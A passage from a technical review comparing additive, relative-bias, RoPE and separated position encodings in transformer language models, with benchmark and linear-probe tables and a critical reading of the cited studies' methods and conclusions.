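The separated model does about as well as the others on standard tests of language understanding (GLUE), of how well a model's vectors represent whole texts (MTEB), and of answering questions about a passage (SQuAD).

| Test | Added | Relative bias | RoPE | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MTEB average | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
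| SQuAD, exact answers | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The additive model is slightly ahead on the first two tests and behind on the third. If adding hurts performance, the effect is too small to appear consistently at this scale.

Lequeu and colleagues report a clearer advantage on Flash-Holmes, a collection of probes for 65 linguistic properties. The separated model scores best or ties for best on 42 of them. On average it also beats a RoPE model with the same total width in four of the five categories.

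These results are much less useful for judging addition. The detailed tables list identical scores for the additive and relative-bias models on all 65 properties, although the two models differ clearly on GLUE. One column was probably copied by mistake, so the additive model's scores may be wrong. The separated model's largest gain over the 720-dimensional RoPE model, from 0.65 to 0.89, is in judging sentence order. A probe for sentence order could do better just because the vector still contains position, even if the model represents words no better.

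### A compressed channel for content

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, separates content from position to save memory. When a language model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token. Latent attention instead stores a short compressed vector for each one, and computes the values and part of each key from it. The rest of the key comes directly from the residual stream and uses RoPE.

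In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) tested what the compressed vector contains. They trained a 114-million-parameter model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional compressed vector. Each head's key has 48 coordinates computed from that vector and 16 for the rotary part. The table compares linear probes trained on the compressed vector and on the residual stream in layer 12.

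| Property | Compressed vector | Residual stream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91% |
| Token identity | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% | 49% |

S and colleagues conclude that the compressed vector keeps information about characters and discards position. They warn against reading the 58 per cent for position as moderate retention, because the residual stream's accuracy is low. They recommend weighting absolute accuracy more heavily when the baseline is weak.

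The absolute figures don't fully support the conclusion either. The paper describes 21.7 per cent accuracy as barely above chance, but chance for 16 ranges is 6.25 per cent, so the probe's accuracy is about three and a half times chance. When chance is subtracted from both accuracies, the compressed vector keeps about half of the position signal that a linear probe finds in the residual stream.

The perfect ratio for characters may also overstate what the vector keeps. Most words in a story don't refer to a character, so a probe that always predicted "no" could be right most of the time. The vector could lose much of its information about characters without a large drop in the probe's accuracy.

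Compression also removes information about tokens. In layer 20, the ratio for token identity falls to 35 per cent, so the loss of position in layer 12 doesn't show that the model discards position in particular. Compressing the residual stream to 128 random directions would be a useful comparison. If that kept more positional information than the trained vector does, the model would be removing position selectively.

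The study can't show whether adding position embeddings to the residual stream has drawbacks, because its model uses RoPE and never adds them. S and colleagues trained only one model, once, and had no matching model with ordinary attention to compare it with. They analysed it after further training on simple children's stories, so the results may differ for other text.

### Changing only the addition

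Concatenation is a special case of addition, so an additive model with 768 dimensions could learn the same split into 48 and 720 dimensions that Lequeu and colleagues imposed. A fair test of addition would start with their separated model and remove its restrictions one at a time, keeping the width, relative bias and prediction method fixed.

Letting heads compare semantic vectors with position vectors would test the effect of the cross terms. Ke and colleagues ran a similar test and found a difference of only 0.17 points. A second step would let token and position embeddings both use all 768 coordinates, with ordinary shared matrices throughout the network, to test the effect of sharing space. If performance fell only at the second step, sharing space would itself be reducing performance, and repeating the test at smaller widths would show whether the loss grows as the space shrinks.
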